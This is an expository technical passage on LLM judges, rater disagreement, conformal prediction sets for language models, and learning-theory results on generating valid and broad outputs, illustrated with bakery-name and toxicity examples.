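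An accuracy of 95 per cent may also be optimistic. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 judge models rate the same responses ten times each. Even the most consistent judges gave their most common rating only 70 to 80 per cent of the time, and some did so less than 50 per cent of the time. These were overall ratings on scales of 1 to 5 and 1 to 10, which are harder to repeat than a yes-or-no judgement on one criterion.

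Training a model against a judge can make the judge less accurate, because the model learns to write what the judge wrongly accepts. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a judge from the same family as the training judge was compared with an outside judge. Before training, it passed answers that the outside judge failed on about a quarter of the physicians' criteria, and after training it did so on nearly half. Developers who measure a judge's error rate on the base model's responses should therefore measure it again on the trained model's responses.

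### When one rater finds two verdicts reasonable

Developers usually test an LLM judge by comparing its verdicts with people's. Each person makes a forced choice, picking one verdict on a comment, such as "toxic" or "not toxic", even if both seem reasonable. The alternative is to let people mark every verdict they find reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls the marked verdicts a response set. A person might mark both because the comment lacks context or because nobody has defined "toxic" precisely. This differs from ordinary disagreement, in which each person is sure of a different answer.

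Forced choice loses information that no later analysis can recover. Suppose 100 people rate two comments, and those who find both verdicts reasonable choose between them at random:

| | Only "toxic" is reasonable | Only "not toxic" is reasonable | Both are reasonable | Choose "toxic" if forced | Mark "toxic" if free to mark both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment A | 35 | 65 | 0 | 35 | 35 |
| Comment B | 20 | 50 | 30 | 35 | 50 |

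Suppose a website removes a comment when at least half of raters find "toxic" a reasonable verdict. Comment A falls below that threshold and comment B meets it, so the site should keep A and remove B. But when each rater must choose a single verdict, both comments get 35 votes for "toxic". Guerdan and colleagues prove that such forced choices reveal which verdicts raters find reasonable only if the task tells raters what to do when several seem reasonable, for instance by choosing a clearly defined "maybe".

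They then tested how much this matters for choosing a judge, using eight commercial models and 11 rating tasks, including toxicity, relevance and factual consistency. Each model rated every item ten times under each kind of instruction. The human raters had given only forced-choice ratings, so the researchers simulated their response sets. They assumed that some fraction of those who chose the negative verdict, such as "not toxic", would also have accepted the positive one, and varied this fraction, called β. For comment B, β is 15 out of 65, or about 0.23.

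For each value of β, the researchers picked the judge that agreed best with people under various measures, then checked how well it did in practice, including whether it would allow and remove the same items as people would. In the toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet looked best under forced choice, while Mistral Small was second worst. Mistral Small was best when measured against the simulated response sets, and Claude's decisions were 30 per cent less consistent with people's. The conference version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* added a ninth model and reports a gap of up to 31 per cent.

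The rankings changed because judges resolve uncertainty in different ways. On a fluency task, the estimated β ranged from 0.1 for one model to 0.53 for another. Two judges can therefore rate the same verdicts as reasonable but choose differently when they must pick one.

The study shows that the choice of a judge can depend on an assumption that cannot be tested with forced-choice data. It does not establish that Mistral Small was the better judge of toxicity, because the human response sets were simulated. In some tasks forced choice picked the right judge, and with KL(people ‖ judge) as the measure of agreement it did nearly as well as response sets until β reached about 0.2 to 0.3. Rating only 100 items in both ways was enough to correct most of the error in a larger forced-choice dataset.

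### Twenty-five opinions on each response

A boundary drawn from human ratings needs enough raters to tell a mediocre response from one that divides opinion, and most collections have about three per response. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 25. They took 50 open-ended requests, sampled 15 responses to each, and had 25 people rate every response from 1 to 5. Another 25 people's verdicts on each of 500 pairs of responses brought the total to 31,250 judgements. (The paper is better known for its claim that different models converge on the same ideas. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute the evidence for that claim, but their objections don't concern the ratings.)

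Raters often disagreed about which of two responses was better, and for some pairs their answers were spread almost evenly over all the options. Jiang and colleagues point out that average ratings were still often similar, which suggests that many open-ended requests have a group of about equally good responses. A reward model that reflected this would give the responses in such a group nearly the same score.

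The study compared average human ratings with scores from 56 language models, six leading reward models and four judges. The correlation between automatic and human scores dropped markedly among responses of similar quality, which the study selected by removing those with unusually high or low ratings. It also dropped on the responses that people disagreed about most. Both results held for ratings of single responses and for comparisons of pairs.

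Jiang and colleagues conclude that reward models handle equally good alternatives poorly. However, the correlation between a reward model's scores and quality would be lower among responses of similar quality even if the model were equally accurate everywhere. Suppose its score is true quality plus random error, each with a standard deviation of one point. The correlation is then 0.71. Among responses whose quality has a standard deviation of only half a point, it falls to 0.45 because quality varies less while the error stays the same. Correlation also does not measure how far apart the scores for equally good responses are, so it only indirectly tests whether a reward model treats them as equally good.

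Either way, the order of the scores is a poor guide for developers to what people prefer among responses they rate about equally.

### Placing the cut-off when raters disagree

An average rating doesn't distinguish a response that everyone likes from one that splits opinion. Suppose all 25 raters give one story a 4, while a second story gets a 5 from twelve raters, a 3 from twelve and a 4 from one. Both average 4. If a rating of 4 or more counts as acceptance, all 25 raters accept the first story, but only 13 accept the second. A majority rule would include both stories, while a unanimity rule would include only the first.

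A unanimity rule becomes stricter as raters are added. If each rater has an independent 95 per cent chance of accepting a good response, three raters will all accept it 86 per cent of the time, but 25 raters will all accept it only 28 per cent of the time. Developers who use this rule therefore have to fix the number of raters. The rule is likely to exclude unusual responses first, because they are the most likely to displease someone. It makes most sense where a single mistake could do serious harm, as with medical advice.

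A majority rule works despite a few careless raters, but it can exclude everything that suits a minority. Suppose 70 per cent of bakers want only plain names and 30 per cent want only puns. Every pun fails, so bakers who like puns never get a name they want, however often they ask. If the cut-off is 25 per cent approval instead, puns enter the set. If a third of the model's names are then puns, a baker who likes puns and asks three times has a 70 per cent chance of seeing at least one. This does little harm to the other bakers, since only 4 per cent of them would get three puns in a row. A low cut-off is therefore reasonable when users see several responses and can ignore the ones they dislike.

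Using the user's own standard avoids imposing other people's tastes. If a baker asks for a pun, the raters' general view of puns no longer matters. But many users don't state a standard, and some don't know what they want until they see it. Users also can't decide alone when a response could harm someone else. Guerdan and colleagues would let whoever uses the judge decide how to treat uncertain cases, so a moderator could remove a comment if even a small share of raters find "toxic" a reasonable verdict. A developer can set a stricter limit for harm than for taste.

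A stricter voting rule admits more responses when people vote on criteria, and fewer when they vote on the responses themselves. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, a criterion needs majority support to stay on the list. Requiring unanimity would leave fewer criteria for a response to meet, so more responses would pass.

### What a pass mark discards

One objection to any pass mark is that it treats a barely adequate response and an excellent one alike, even when the difference between them is real. If 25 people rate each response and their ratings have a standard deviation of one point, a gap of about 0.55 between two averages is statistically significant at the usual 95 per cent level. With a pass mark of 3.5, responses that average 3.7 and 4.7 both pass, although people clearly prefer the second.

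Smaller gaps between ratings carry much less information, and automatic judges produce many of them. Girrbach and colleagues found that these judges' ratings cluster near the top of the scale. When Llama 70B rated pairs of responses from 1 to 5, it agreed with GPT-4's preference in 50 per cent of pairs and gave both responses the same rating in another 42 per cent. A developer who ranks responses by such ratings is often comparing scores that are equal or that might swap order on a second run.

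When the same judge used a scale of 1 to 10, ties fell to 27 per cent of pairs. The share ranked correctly rose by 11 percentage points and the share ranked wrongly by 4, so the finer scale captured differences that the coarser one had missed. Girrbach and colleagues also averaged the possible ratings, weighting each by the probability the judge assigned to it, instead of drawing one rating at random. This removed the variation between runs and was usually at least as accurate as ordinary ratings for comparing two responses.

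Girrbach and colleagues found that a judge's probabilities of answering "yes" mostly lie close to 0 or 1, which limits how much of this detail they preserve. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) reports the same problem for rubric criteria, where confident probabilities behave almost like a pass or fail. Its alternative keeps score differences within the range between the current batch's typical low and high scores, and trims only what lies outside that range. This helps rank responses within a batch, but it does not supply a fixed boundary, because the range changes with the batch.

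Finer or repeated measurement cannot remove a consistent bias. If a judge overrates long answers, averaging a hundred of its ratings reduces the noise but leaves the score too high. A pass mark limits the effect of this bias, because lengthening a response that already passes does not increase its reward.

Because the judge's ratings are noisy, a response whose quality is exactly at the cut-off passes about half the time, and a tiny difference in its rating decides whether it is accepted or rejected. To limit the effect of this noise, a developer can have the judge rate borderline responses several times and place the cut-off where few responses fall.

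## Conformal prediction: sets with a statistical guarantee

A developer who puts a cut-off on a noisy score usually doesn't know how often the result will be wrong. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses past cases to choose a cut-off with a known error rate. It returns a set of answers instead of a single one, and guarantees that the set contains the right answer at least, say, 90 per cent of the time. It works with any model, though a worse model needs larger sets.

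### How split conformal prediction works

The most common version is split conformal prediction. Suppose a model answers multiple-choice questions by giving each option a probability, and the developer accepts a 10 per cent error rate.

1. **Choose a score.** The score measures how badly an answer fits the question according to the model. A simple choice is one minus the answer's probability, so an answer with probability 0.30 scores 0.70.
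2. **Score a calibration set.** The developer takes 99 questions that the model was not trained on and computes the score of the correct answer to each.
3. **Find the threshold.** The developer sorts the 99 scores and takes the one in position (99 + 1) × 0.90 = 90, counting from the smallest. This position is a quantile of the scores.
4. **Build the set.** For a new question, the set contains every option that scores no higher than the threshold.

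If the 90th smallest score is 0.85, the set contains every option with a probability of at least 0.15. When the model gives four options probabilities of 0.55, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05, the set contains the first three. When it gives one option a probability of 0.95, the set contains only that option.

This works because, if the new question is like the calibration questions, the score of its correct answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions when ranked from lowest to highest with the 99 calibration scores. If it takes one of the first 90, it is no higher than the threshold, so the set contains the correct answer 90 per cent of the time, or slightly more if some scores are tied. With only eight calibration questions, the threshold would have to be the ninth-lowest calibration score, which does not exist, so the set would have to contain every option.

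The argument assumes that the calibration and test questions are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 questions is equally likely. This fails if the developer calibrates on trivia and users ask about medicine. Shahrokhi, Roy and colleagues (2025) stress in *Conformal Prediction Sets for Deep Generative Models via Reduction to Conformal Regression* that the guarantee holds on average over questions, not for each one. For example, if the set always contains the right answer for the easiest 80 per cent of questions but only half the time for the rest, the average is still 90 per cent.

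### Conformal Language Modeling

It is impossible to score every possible text the way one can score the few options of a multiple-choice question, so *Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) builds the set by sampling. The method assumes an admission function, a pass/fail test of whether a response is acceptable. This test can be an automatic comparison with a reference answer or a judgment by human raters, and the developer needs it only for the calibration prompts.

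For a new prompt, the procedure repeats three steps:

1. The model samples a response.
2. The procedure rejects the response if its estimated quality is too low, or if it overlaps too much with a response already in the set. Otherwise, the response joins the set.
3. The procedure stops if a confidence score for the whole set is high enough, or if it has reached the maximum number of samples.

If every sample had the same known chance p of being acceptable, the procedure could stop after log ε / log(1 − p) samples, rounded up, for an error rate of ε. The bakery's base model offers a free name 60 per cent of the time, so three samples are enough for an error rate of 10 per cent. The chance that all three names are taken is 0.4³, or 6.4 per cent.

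In practice p is unknown and varies between prompts, so Quach and colleagues calibrate the thresholds for quality, overlap and confidence together. They try many combinations and count the calibration prompts for which the final set has no acceptable response. A combination qualifies only if its count is so low that it would be very unlikely if the true error rate were above the target. For example, with 100 prompts, a target of 10 per cent and a 5 per cent risk of a wrong conclusion, a single combination chosen in advance qualifies if it fails on at most four prompts. Trying several combinations requires a correction for the extra chances to pass by luck. The method then picks a qualifying combination that gives small sets and wastes few samples. If none qualifies, it returns no set.

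The experiments covered three tasks, with at most 20 samples per prompt:

| Task | Model | A response is acceptable if |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray reports | A small image-to-text model | an automatic labeller gives it the same 14 labels as the radiologist's report |
| News summaries | T5-XL | it overlaps enough with a human summary |
| Trivia questions | LLaMA-13B | it exactly matches a reference answer |

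Over 100 trials, the average error rate was often close to the target and never exceeded it. On trivia, stopping rules based on the model's probabilities produced sets that were, on average, less than half the size of those produced by taking a fixed number of samples. On the two tasks with longer texts, taking a fixed number produced sets of comparable size, but stopping when the best response looked good enough wasted fewer samples.

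The guarantee depends on the admission function, which tests whether a response is acceptable. Quach and colleagues prove that the guarantee still holds if this test is too strict, because a set with a response that passes must contain an acceptable one. The guarantee may not hold if the test is too lenient, because an unacceptable response can pass.

### One acceptable response is enough

In one of the X-ray examples, the procedure stopped after three reports. The first two failed the admission test, and one of them described signs of past asbestos exposure that the radiologist had not mentioned. The third passed, so the set counted as a success. But the 14 labels don't distinguish left from right, and this report placed scarring only at the top of the right lung, while the radiologist had described it at the top of both lungs and the base of the left.

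A set that contains an acceptable response may also contain unacceptable ones, and may leave out many good ones. The bakery names show the difference:

| Set of names | At least one is free | All are free | No free name is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising Loaf, Golden Crust, The Bakery | yes | no | no |
| Rising Loaf | yes | yes | no |
| All six names | yes | no | yes |
| The four free names | yes | yes | yes |

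Conformal Language Modeling guarantees only that at least one response is acceptable, as do its successors, even those with a filter. In *SAFER*, Wang, Fan and Wang (2025) first calibrate the number of samples, then remove answers the model is uncertain about. They choose the filter's threshold so that it rarely removes every acceptable answer, not so that it removes most of the bad ones. With a 5 per cent error allowance for sampling and 10 per cent for filtering, the combined limit was 14.5 per cent. Llama 3.1 8B had an error rate of 13.2 per cent on trivia, within the limit, but this figure does not measure how many wrong answers remained in the sets.

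A guarantee that the set contains at least one acceptable answer is valuable for a trivia question, where finding one right answer is most of the problem. It is often too easy to meet when a request has many good answers. A model that always answers "Rising Loaf" meets it with one sample per request, despite complete mode collapse.

### When the model never samples an acceptable answer

No filter can recover an answer that the model did not produce. Shahrokhi and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini solved about 85 per cent of the problems in MATH, a mathematics benchmark, within 25 attempts. A method that selects from those attempts therefore can't guarantee an error rate below about 15 per cent. Conformal Language Modeling returned no sets until the permitted error rate reached 20 per cent, because its filters also sometimes discarded correct solutions.

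Some earlier methods assumed that this never happens, or dropped the calibration questions on which it did. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MiRD*, instead split the error rate into two parts:

error rate = P(no acceptable sample) + P(some acceptable sample) × P(the filter removes them all)

Researchers measured how often Llama 3.1 failed to produce any acceptable answer to a trivia question. The similarity tests compare the answer with a reference answer, while the entailment test requires each to imply the other.

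| Model and admission test | No acceptable answer in 5 samples | In 20 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, similarity of at least 0.5 | 1.1% | 0.4% |
| 8B, similarity of at least 0.7 | 13.5% | 7.6% |
| 8B, entailment both ways | 17.8% | 10.7% |
| 70B, entailment both ways | 6.9% | 4.5% |

The strictness of the boundary mattered more than the number of samples. With the 8B model, 20 samples and the entailment test, the error rate before filtering was 10.7 per cent. If a filter then removed every acceptable answer in 5 per cent of the remaining cases, the total error rate would be 10.7 + 0.05 × 89.3, or about 15.2 per cent.

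*Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) estimates the lowest achievable error rate before giving a guarantee. The estimate is the number of calibration prompts without an acceptable sample, divided by one more than the total number of calibration prompts. If 20 of 99 prompts have no acceptable sample, the estimate is 20 per cent. The rule that sets the threshold adds one more failure as a precaution, so in this case the target error rate must be at least 21 per cent.

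The experiments used six datasets of 4,000 questions each, including medical and financial ones, and five models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, with 20 samples per question. They measured coverage, the share of questions whose set contains an acceptable answer. Coverage generally matched or exceeded the promised level when the target error rate was at or above the floor, and usually fell short when the target was below it. Drawing more samples lowered the floor, but each additional sample lowered it by less than the one before.

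In *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation*, Azizi (2026) calls the same limit the matchability ceiling. A question is matchable if at least one group of sampled answers with the same meaning matches the reference answer. Coverage cannot exceed the share of matchable questions. Azizi tested three models on 2,104 questions from six datasets. Each model wrote five clarified versions of each question and answered each version ten times.

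Only two of the 18 combinations of model and dataset reached the target of 90 per cent coverage. In 16 of the 18, coverage exactly equalled the share of matchable questions. With Qwen3-8B, for instance, both figures were 81.1 per cent on TriviaQA and 36.7 per cent on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Across all the datasets, the share of matchable questions rose only slightly with a larger model, from 61.1 per cent with Qwen3-8B to 66.0 per cent with Qwen3-32B.

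These results do not contradict the conformal theorem, which concerns scores. Azizi gives an unmatchable question the worst possible score. If many calibration questions have that score, the threshold rises until the sets include nearly every sampled answer. The missing answer's score may then be within the threshold even though the answer isn't in the set.

One way to allow for a missing answer is to add a label for "everything else" to the set when necessary, as *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) does. The paper estimates the probability of unseen answers with the Good–Turing formula, which divides the number of answers that appeared exactly once by the number of samples. If four of ten samples are answers that appeared only once, the estimate is 40 per cent. On GSM8K, a set of arithmetic problems, the method needed the label in 16 per cent of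 sets to reach 95 per cent coverage, compared with 70 per cent for Conformal Language Modeling adapted to use the same label.

The Good–Turing formula estimates how likely the model is to say something new, not how likely the right answer is to be missing. For example, a model that gives the same wrong answer ten times gets an estimate of zero. In Azizi's comparison, the estimate was only slightly better than chance at identifying questions whose reference answer was missing.

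### What a generation target would need

To use a conformal set as a target for generation, a developer would first have to limit the share of unacceptable responses in it. Quach and colleagues also use calibration to do something similar for parts of a response. They select sentences from the sampled texts, with a guarantee that for at least a chosen share of prompts, every selected sentence is correct. Selecting nothing would satisfy this guarantee, so the method selects as many sentences as the guarantee allows. In one difficult X-ray example it selected none. Four of these researchers had also published work in 2022 on conformal sets with limited false positives.

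Such a limit has to apply to the responses that users see. For models that may decline to answer, *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) argues for controlling how often the model is correct when it does answer. If a model answers 20 of 100 prompts and gets 10 of those answers wrong, it has given a wrong answer to only 10 per cent of the prompts, but half of its answers are wrong.

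The guarantee would also have to hold for each kind of prompt, since good results on shop names don't help someone who asks for medical advice. Quach and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee may not hold for a particular type of input. A developer can calibrate each group of prompts separately, but every group then needs its own labelled examples. Split conformal prediction needs at least nine examples per group to set a useful threshold for an error rate of 10 per cent, and at least 99 for 1 per cent.

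Azizi uses a classifier to predict, before the model answers, which questions are matchable, and calibrates separately on those. Average coverage was 74 per cent in this group and 65 per cent overall. The group leaves out many of the hard questions, so the higher figure doesn't show that the method did better on the same questions. The classifier's mistakes also limit the guarantee. If 20 per cent of the questions it selects are unmatchable, coverage in the group can't exceed 80 per cent, whatever the threshold.

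Finally, these methods return a list of responses but don't specify how to sample from it. If a developer drew uniformly from the set of "Rising Loaf", "Golden Crust" and "The Bakery", two out of three replies would be names that are already taken.

Conformal Language Modeling encourages some variety by rejecting responses that share too much wording with earlier ones. It could reject "The Rising Loaf" after "Rising Loaf", although it might keep the same idea in different words. But its stopping rule limits breadth, because sampling ends once a confidence score is high enough that the set contains at least one acceptable response, and the calibration favours small sets. Building a generation target would require searching beyond the first acceptable response, then assigning probabilities to the responses found, either in the base model's proportions or equally across strings or ideas.

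## What can be learned about the acceptable set from good examples alone

Conformal methods need someone to test whether a response is acceptable, but developers often have only examples of good responses, such as a collection of published stories. Learning theorists have shown that, in general, such examples are enough to keep producing new acceptable items forever, but not to produce all of them.

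### Language generation in the limit

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, describe the problem as a game. There is a possibly infinite list of candidate sets, each containing infinitely many strings. An opponent secretly picks one set as the true set and shows its members one at a time, in any order, as long as every member eventually appears. After each example, the generator outputs a string it has not yet seen, and it is never told whether that string belongs to the true set. The generator succeeds if, from some point on, all its outputs are new members of the true set.

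In an older version of the game, the task is to name the true set. Mark Gold proved in 1967 that this is impossible even for some simple collections, and in 1980 Dana Angluin described exactly which collections allow it. By contrast, Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that generation is possible for every countable collection, meaning one whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

For example, suppose the strings are whole numbers, and each candidate set consists of the multiples of a power of two (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on) plus a finite list of exceptions. One candidate is the set of all whole numbers, and another is the multiples of 1,024 plus every number from 1 to 500. If the examples so far are the numbers from 1 to 500, both candidates fit. Further examples can rule out this list of exceptions, but some longer list will always fit the examples seen so far.

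A generator can succeed anyway by giving a new multiple of 2 on its first turn, of 4 on its second, of 8 on its third, and so on. If the true set contains the multiples of 1,024, every output from the tenth turn on is valid. But the outputs are sparse. The output on turn t is at least 2^t, so at most 19 are below a million, even if every whole number is valid.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's general method has the same weakness. On turn t it takes the first t candidates on the list and discards any that conflict with the examples. A remaining candidate is "critical" if every remaining candidate before it on the list contains it, and the method generates from the last critical one. The critical candidates form a chain in which each contains the next. The true set eventually joins this chain permanently, and every candidate after it in the chain is a subset of it, so the outputs are valid from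 then on. But the method cannot identify which candidate is the true set, so it keeps moving down the chain to sets that may be smaller and smaller parts of the true one.

### Why full breadth is usually impossible

A model that only writes "I am a language model" never makes a false statement, but it is useless. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) use this example in *On the Limits of Language Generation* to explain why a generator needs breadth as well as validity. They ask whether the set of strings a generator can output can eventually match the unseen part of the true set exactly. In their main setting, the examples are drawn at random rather than chosen by an opponent. They prove that if the collection of candidate sets doesn't allow a learner to identify the true one, no generator in a broad class can achieve this. The class includes any system that writes one token at a time.

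*On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) extends the result to every kind of generator. Full breadth is possible exactly when identification is possible, and identification requires Angluin's condition. Under this condition, each candidate must have a finite group of members, called a tell-tale, that is not fully contained in any smaller candidate inside it. In the example above, the set of all whole numbers has no tell-tale, because the even numbers plus any finite group of whole numbers form a smaller candidate that contains that group.

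An opponent can exploit this by listing a smaller candidate until the generator's range matches the unseen part of that candidate. The opponent then shows the smallest number it has not yet shown, switches to another of the smaller candidates that contains all the examples so far, and repeats these steps. If the generator never matches at some stage, it fails on the current candidate. If it matches at every stage, the examples eventually include every whole number, and the generator's range has been too narrow infinitely many times.

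For some collections of possible sets, a generator can eventually avoid invalid outputs while missing only finitely many valid ones. Suppose the true set is either all whole numbers or all except one. On turn t, the generator can exclude every number up to t that it has not seen. It will eventually exclude the forbidden number, if there is one, and it always leaves out only finitely many valid numbers. However, the set of numbers it can produce may never stop changing. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that if a generator must settle on a fixed set of outputs, missing finitely many strings is no easier than missing none. Even without that requirement, no generator can achieve the weaker goal of missing only finitely many strings for the regular languages, a standard family of simple text patterns.

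### What examples of invalid strings add

Gold showed that a learner that also sees invalid strings, with every string correctly labeled, can identify the true set in any countable collection. The learner keeps the first candidate on the list that is consistent with all the labels so far. Every wrong candidate differs from the true set on at least one string, so it is ruled out once that string's label appears.

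With valid examples only, this procedure can get stuck on a wrong candidate. Suppose the first candidate on the list is the set of all whole numbers and the true set is the even numbers. No even number contradicts the first candidate, so the learner never moves on. A single label marking 3 as invalid would rule that candidate out.

Kalavasis and colleagues therefore suggest that human feedback after pre-training can reduce false statements while limiting mode collapse. The theorem only partly supports this, because it assumes that every string eventually gets a correct label. A judge or verifier usually labels only what the model writes, and a judge also makes mistakes.

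A generator might also choose which strings to ask about. *On the Sample Complexity of Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) proves that, for a finite list of candidates, f well-chosen questions can eliminate at least f of them. The generator then needs no more examples than it would for the hardest list with f fewer candidates. *Query Feedback and Teaching for Stable and Certifiable Language Generation* (2026) studies a stricter goal, in which the generator must announce when its outputs have become safe. From then on, its outputs must be valid for every candidate that fits the examples and answers. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's game has no such announcement, so a developer would not know when to start trusting the generator.

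### How much of the set a generator can cover

Full breadth is all or nothing, so Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Density Measures for Language Generation*, measure partial coverage. They put the members of the true set in a fixed order and count how many of the first N the generator ever outputs:

lower density = lim inf, as N grows, of (outputs among the first N members) / N

The "lim inf" is the lowest level the share keeps approaching, however far one goes. For the generator that covers at most 19 of the first million numbers, the lim inf is zero. Kleinberg and Wei found a method that guarantees at least 1/8 for every countable collection. In *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (2025), they raised the guarantee to 1/2. No method can guarantee more, because outputs must be new and the opponent can show about half the members before the generator reaches them.

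In the example with powers of two, a simple rule achieves one half. The generator finds the highest power of two that divides the latest example and outputs the smallest unused multiple of that power. For example, after 12 it outputs the smallest unused multiple of 4. If examples don't repeat, the exceptions stop appearing after finitely many turns, and every later output is valid.

To count the coverage, suppose that every whole number is valid. Each time the opponent is first to take a number up to a million, the generator replies with another number in that range, unless no suitable one is left. The generator can lack a suitable reply only once for each power of two, so at most 20 times. It therefore ends up with at least 499,990 of the first million numbers, compared with at most 19 before.

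Real training data never contain every good response. Kleinberg and Wei also let the opponent permanently leave out members of the set. If the examples have lower density α in the true set, a generator can still guarantee that its output has lower density at least α/2. For instance, if the examples cover a fifth of the set, the generator can cover at least a tenth.

### Gaps that no valid generator can avoid

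A generator can have high density and still leave large gaps. Suppose it outputs every whole number except 2 to 3, 4 to 6, 8 to 11, and so on, where the kth gap starts at 2^k and contains k + 1 numbers. By the end of the twentieth gap, just past a million, it has missed only 230 numbers. Its density is 1, but the gaps grow without limit. If nearby numbers represented similar texts, a gap could be a whole subject or style that the generator never produces.

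Kleinberg and Wei (2026), in *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation*, measure coverage with lower Banach density, which is based on the worst-covered long stretches of the set, wherever they lie. They prove that for some countable collections, every generator that eventually produces only valid outputs must leave arbitrarily long stretches almost empty, even though a generator can cover half of the set overall.

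*Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026), also by Kleinberg and Wei, explains where the loss comes from when the strings lie along a line. A chain of ever smaller candidates divides the true set into layers, each made up of the strings that drop out at one step, with the smallest candidate as the last layer. The opponent can take the first string in each layer, so for a given chain the generator can count on only half of each layer, rounded down:

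share of a stretch = Σ ⌊(strings of the layer in the stretch) / 2⌋ / (strings in the stretch)

The sum is over all layers. For a stretch of 12 strings, the result depends on how the layers divide it:

| Layers in the stretch | Strings the generator can count on |
|---|---|
| One layer of 12 | 6 |
| Four layers of 3 | 4 |
| Twelve layers of 1 | 0 |

The exact guarantee depends on all the chains that the collection allows. It can be any number from 0 to 1/2, and a single generator achieves the best value for every possible true set. But in two or more dimensions, which is closer to how language models represent the similarity of texts, the best generator for one possible true set may cover another less well. A designer then has to decide which set to favour.

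### Why a trained model may do better, or worse

In these theorems, every candidate is a serious possibility. After seeing the numbers from 1 to 500, most people would guess that all whole numbers are valid, not that the rule is multiples of 1,024 with 500 exceptions. A trained model's architecture and its training on other text also strongly bias it toward some explanations. This bias cannot remove the impossibility, since the strange rule might be the true one, but if strange rules are rare, the model will usually generalize correctly. Random examples alone are not enough, because Kalavasis and colleagues' impossibility result holds for them too.

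Most of the guarantees also allow a generator to make any finite number of errors before it becomes valid, but a developer with a fixed dataset can't keep adding examples until that happens. *PAC Learning to Sample* (2026) instead studies what can be learned from a finite sample, allowing a small share of invalid outputs and a small loss of breadth. It points out that validity and breadth are each trivial to achieve alone, because a sampler that only repeats its training examples avoids invalid outputs and one that can output every string has full breadth.

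Allowing a generator to make errors does not always allow more breadth. In *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) let the generator make errors indefinitely at a limited rate. For every rate above zero and every density from 0 to 1/2, they construct a collection that requires at least that error rate and allows no more than that density, even if the generator makes more errors. These collections are uncountable, so they don't contradict the guaranteed density of 1/2 for countable ones.

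The definitions of breadth concern which strings a generator can output, not how often it outputs them. A standard language model gives every token a nonzero probability, so without a cut-off it can produce any string. By the strict definition, it has full breadth but is never valid, and it would still have full breadth if it answered "Rising Loaf" 99.9 per cent of the time. Density has a similar limitation, because it counts each string once over an endless run and treats two wordings of one idea as two strings. The theorems therefore concern the boundary of the acceptable set much more than how to sample within it, and the trade-off between precision and coverage in trained models is a separate, experimental question.

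### One correct answer to each question

Training data for an assistant usually pair each question with one good answer, although many others would have been just as good. The usual way to learn from such data is maximum likelihood, which chooses the model that gives the observed answers the highest probability. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) show in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* that this method can fail in two ways, even if every demonstration is correct.

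Suppose every question has two possible answers, A and B, and only A is ever correct. All the demonstrations show A, so they fit both the true rule and the rule that both answers are always correct. If the learner may choose any distribution over the answers that one of these rules allows, maximum likelihood determines its behavior only on questions it has seen. It could answer B to every new question without lowering the likelihood of the data.

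Assuming that the expert picks uniformly among the correct answers is a risky way to fix this, even though picking uniformly may be a sensible goal for the learner. Suppose there are 20 possible names for a bakery and two theories about which are available. The true theory lists 11 names, the false one lists 10, and only "Rising Loaf" is on both lists. The expert always suggests "Rising Loaf". Each demonstration has probability 1/11 under the true theory and 1/10 under the false one, so maximum likelihood picks the false theory, and more data strengthen that preference. The learner then draws uniformly from the false list, and on average nine out of ten of its suggestions are names already in use.

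Joshi and colleagues' alternative makes no assumption about how the expert chooses among correct answers. It assumes only that the true rule for which answers are correct belongs to a known, finite collection of rules. The learner starts by giving every rule a weight of 1, then repeats these steps for each question:

1. It gives the answer with the most support, adding up the weights of the rules that accept each answer.
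2. It sees the expert's answer, which may differ from its own. Nobody tells it whether its own answer was correct.
3. It sets the weight of every rule that rejects the expert's answer to zero.
4. It doubles the weight of every rule that accepts the expert's answer but rejects its own.

The total weight never increases. The learner's answer had the most support, so the rules that lose their weight for rejecting the expert's answer weigh at least as much as those that double. Meanwhile, the weight of the true rule doubles every time the learner makes a mistake. After M mistakes it is 2^M, which can't exceed the total, so

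2^M ≤ number of rules

With 1,000 rules, the learner makes at most nine mistakes, however many questions it gets. A simple majority vote among the rules that fit the data is only guaranteed to make at most 999.

For questions drawn at random, this leads to a bound on the number of demonstrations needed, up to a constant factor:

(log |R| + log(1/δ)) / ε

Here |R| is the number of rules, ε is how far the learner's accuracy may fall below the expert's, and δ is the chance that it falls further. Halving ε doubles the number of demonstrations. If the expert sometimes makes mistakes, ε² replaces ε in the general bound, so halving ε quadruples the number. The number of demonstrations does not depend on how many correct answers each question has.

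The bound is less useful for a large neural network. If the rules are all the settings of a reward model with a billion 32-bit parameters, log₂|R| is 32 billion, and the learner can't store a weight for each rule. The true rule may also be missing from the collection. *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David, 2026) studies this case under three kinds of feedback. Depending on the feedback, the number of extra mistakes the learner makes compared with the best rule in the collection can stay constant, grow more slowly than the number of questions, or grow in proportion to it.

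### Why this method does not aim for breadth

Joshi and colleagues aim to produce one good answer to each question rather than every good answer. They argue that users usually want only one, such as a proof for a mathematics competition. Their learner gives the answer with the most support, which favours safe choices over unusual ones.

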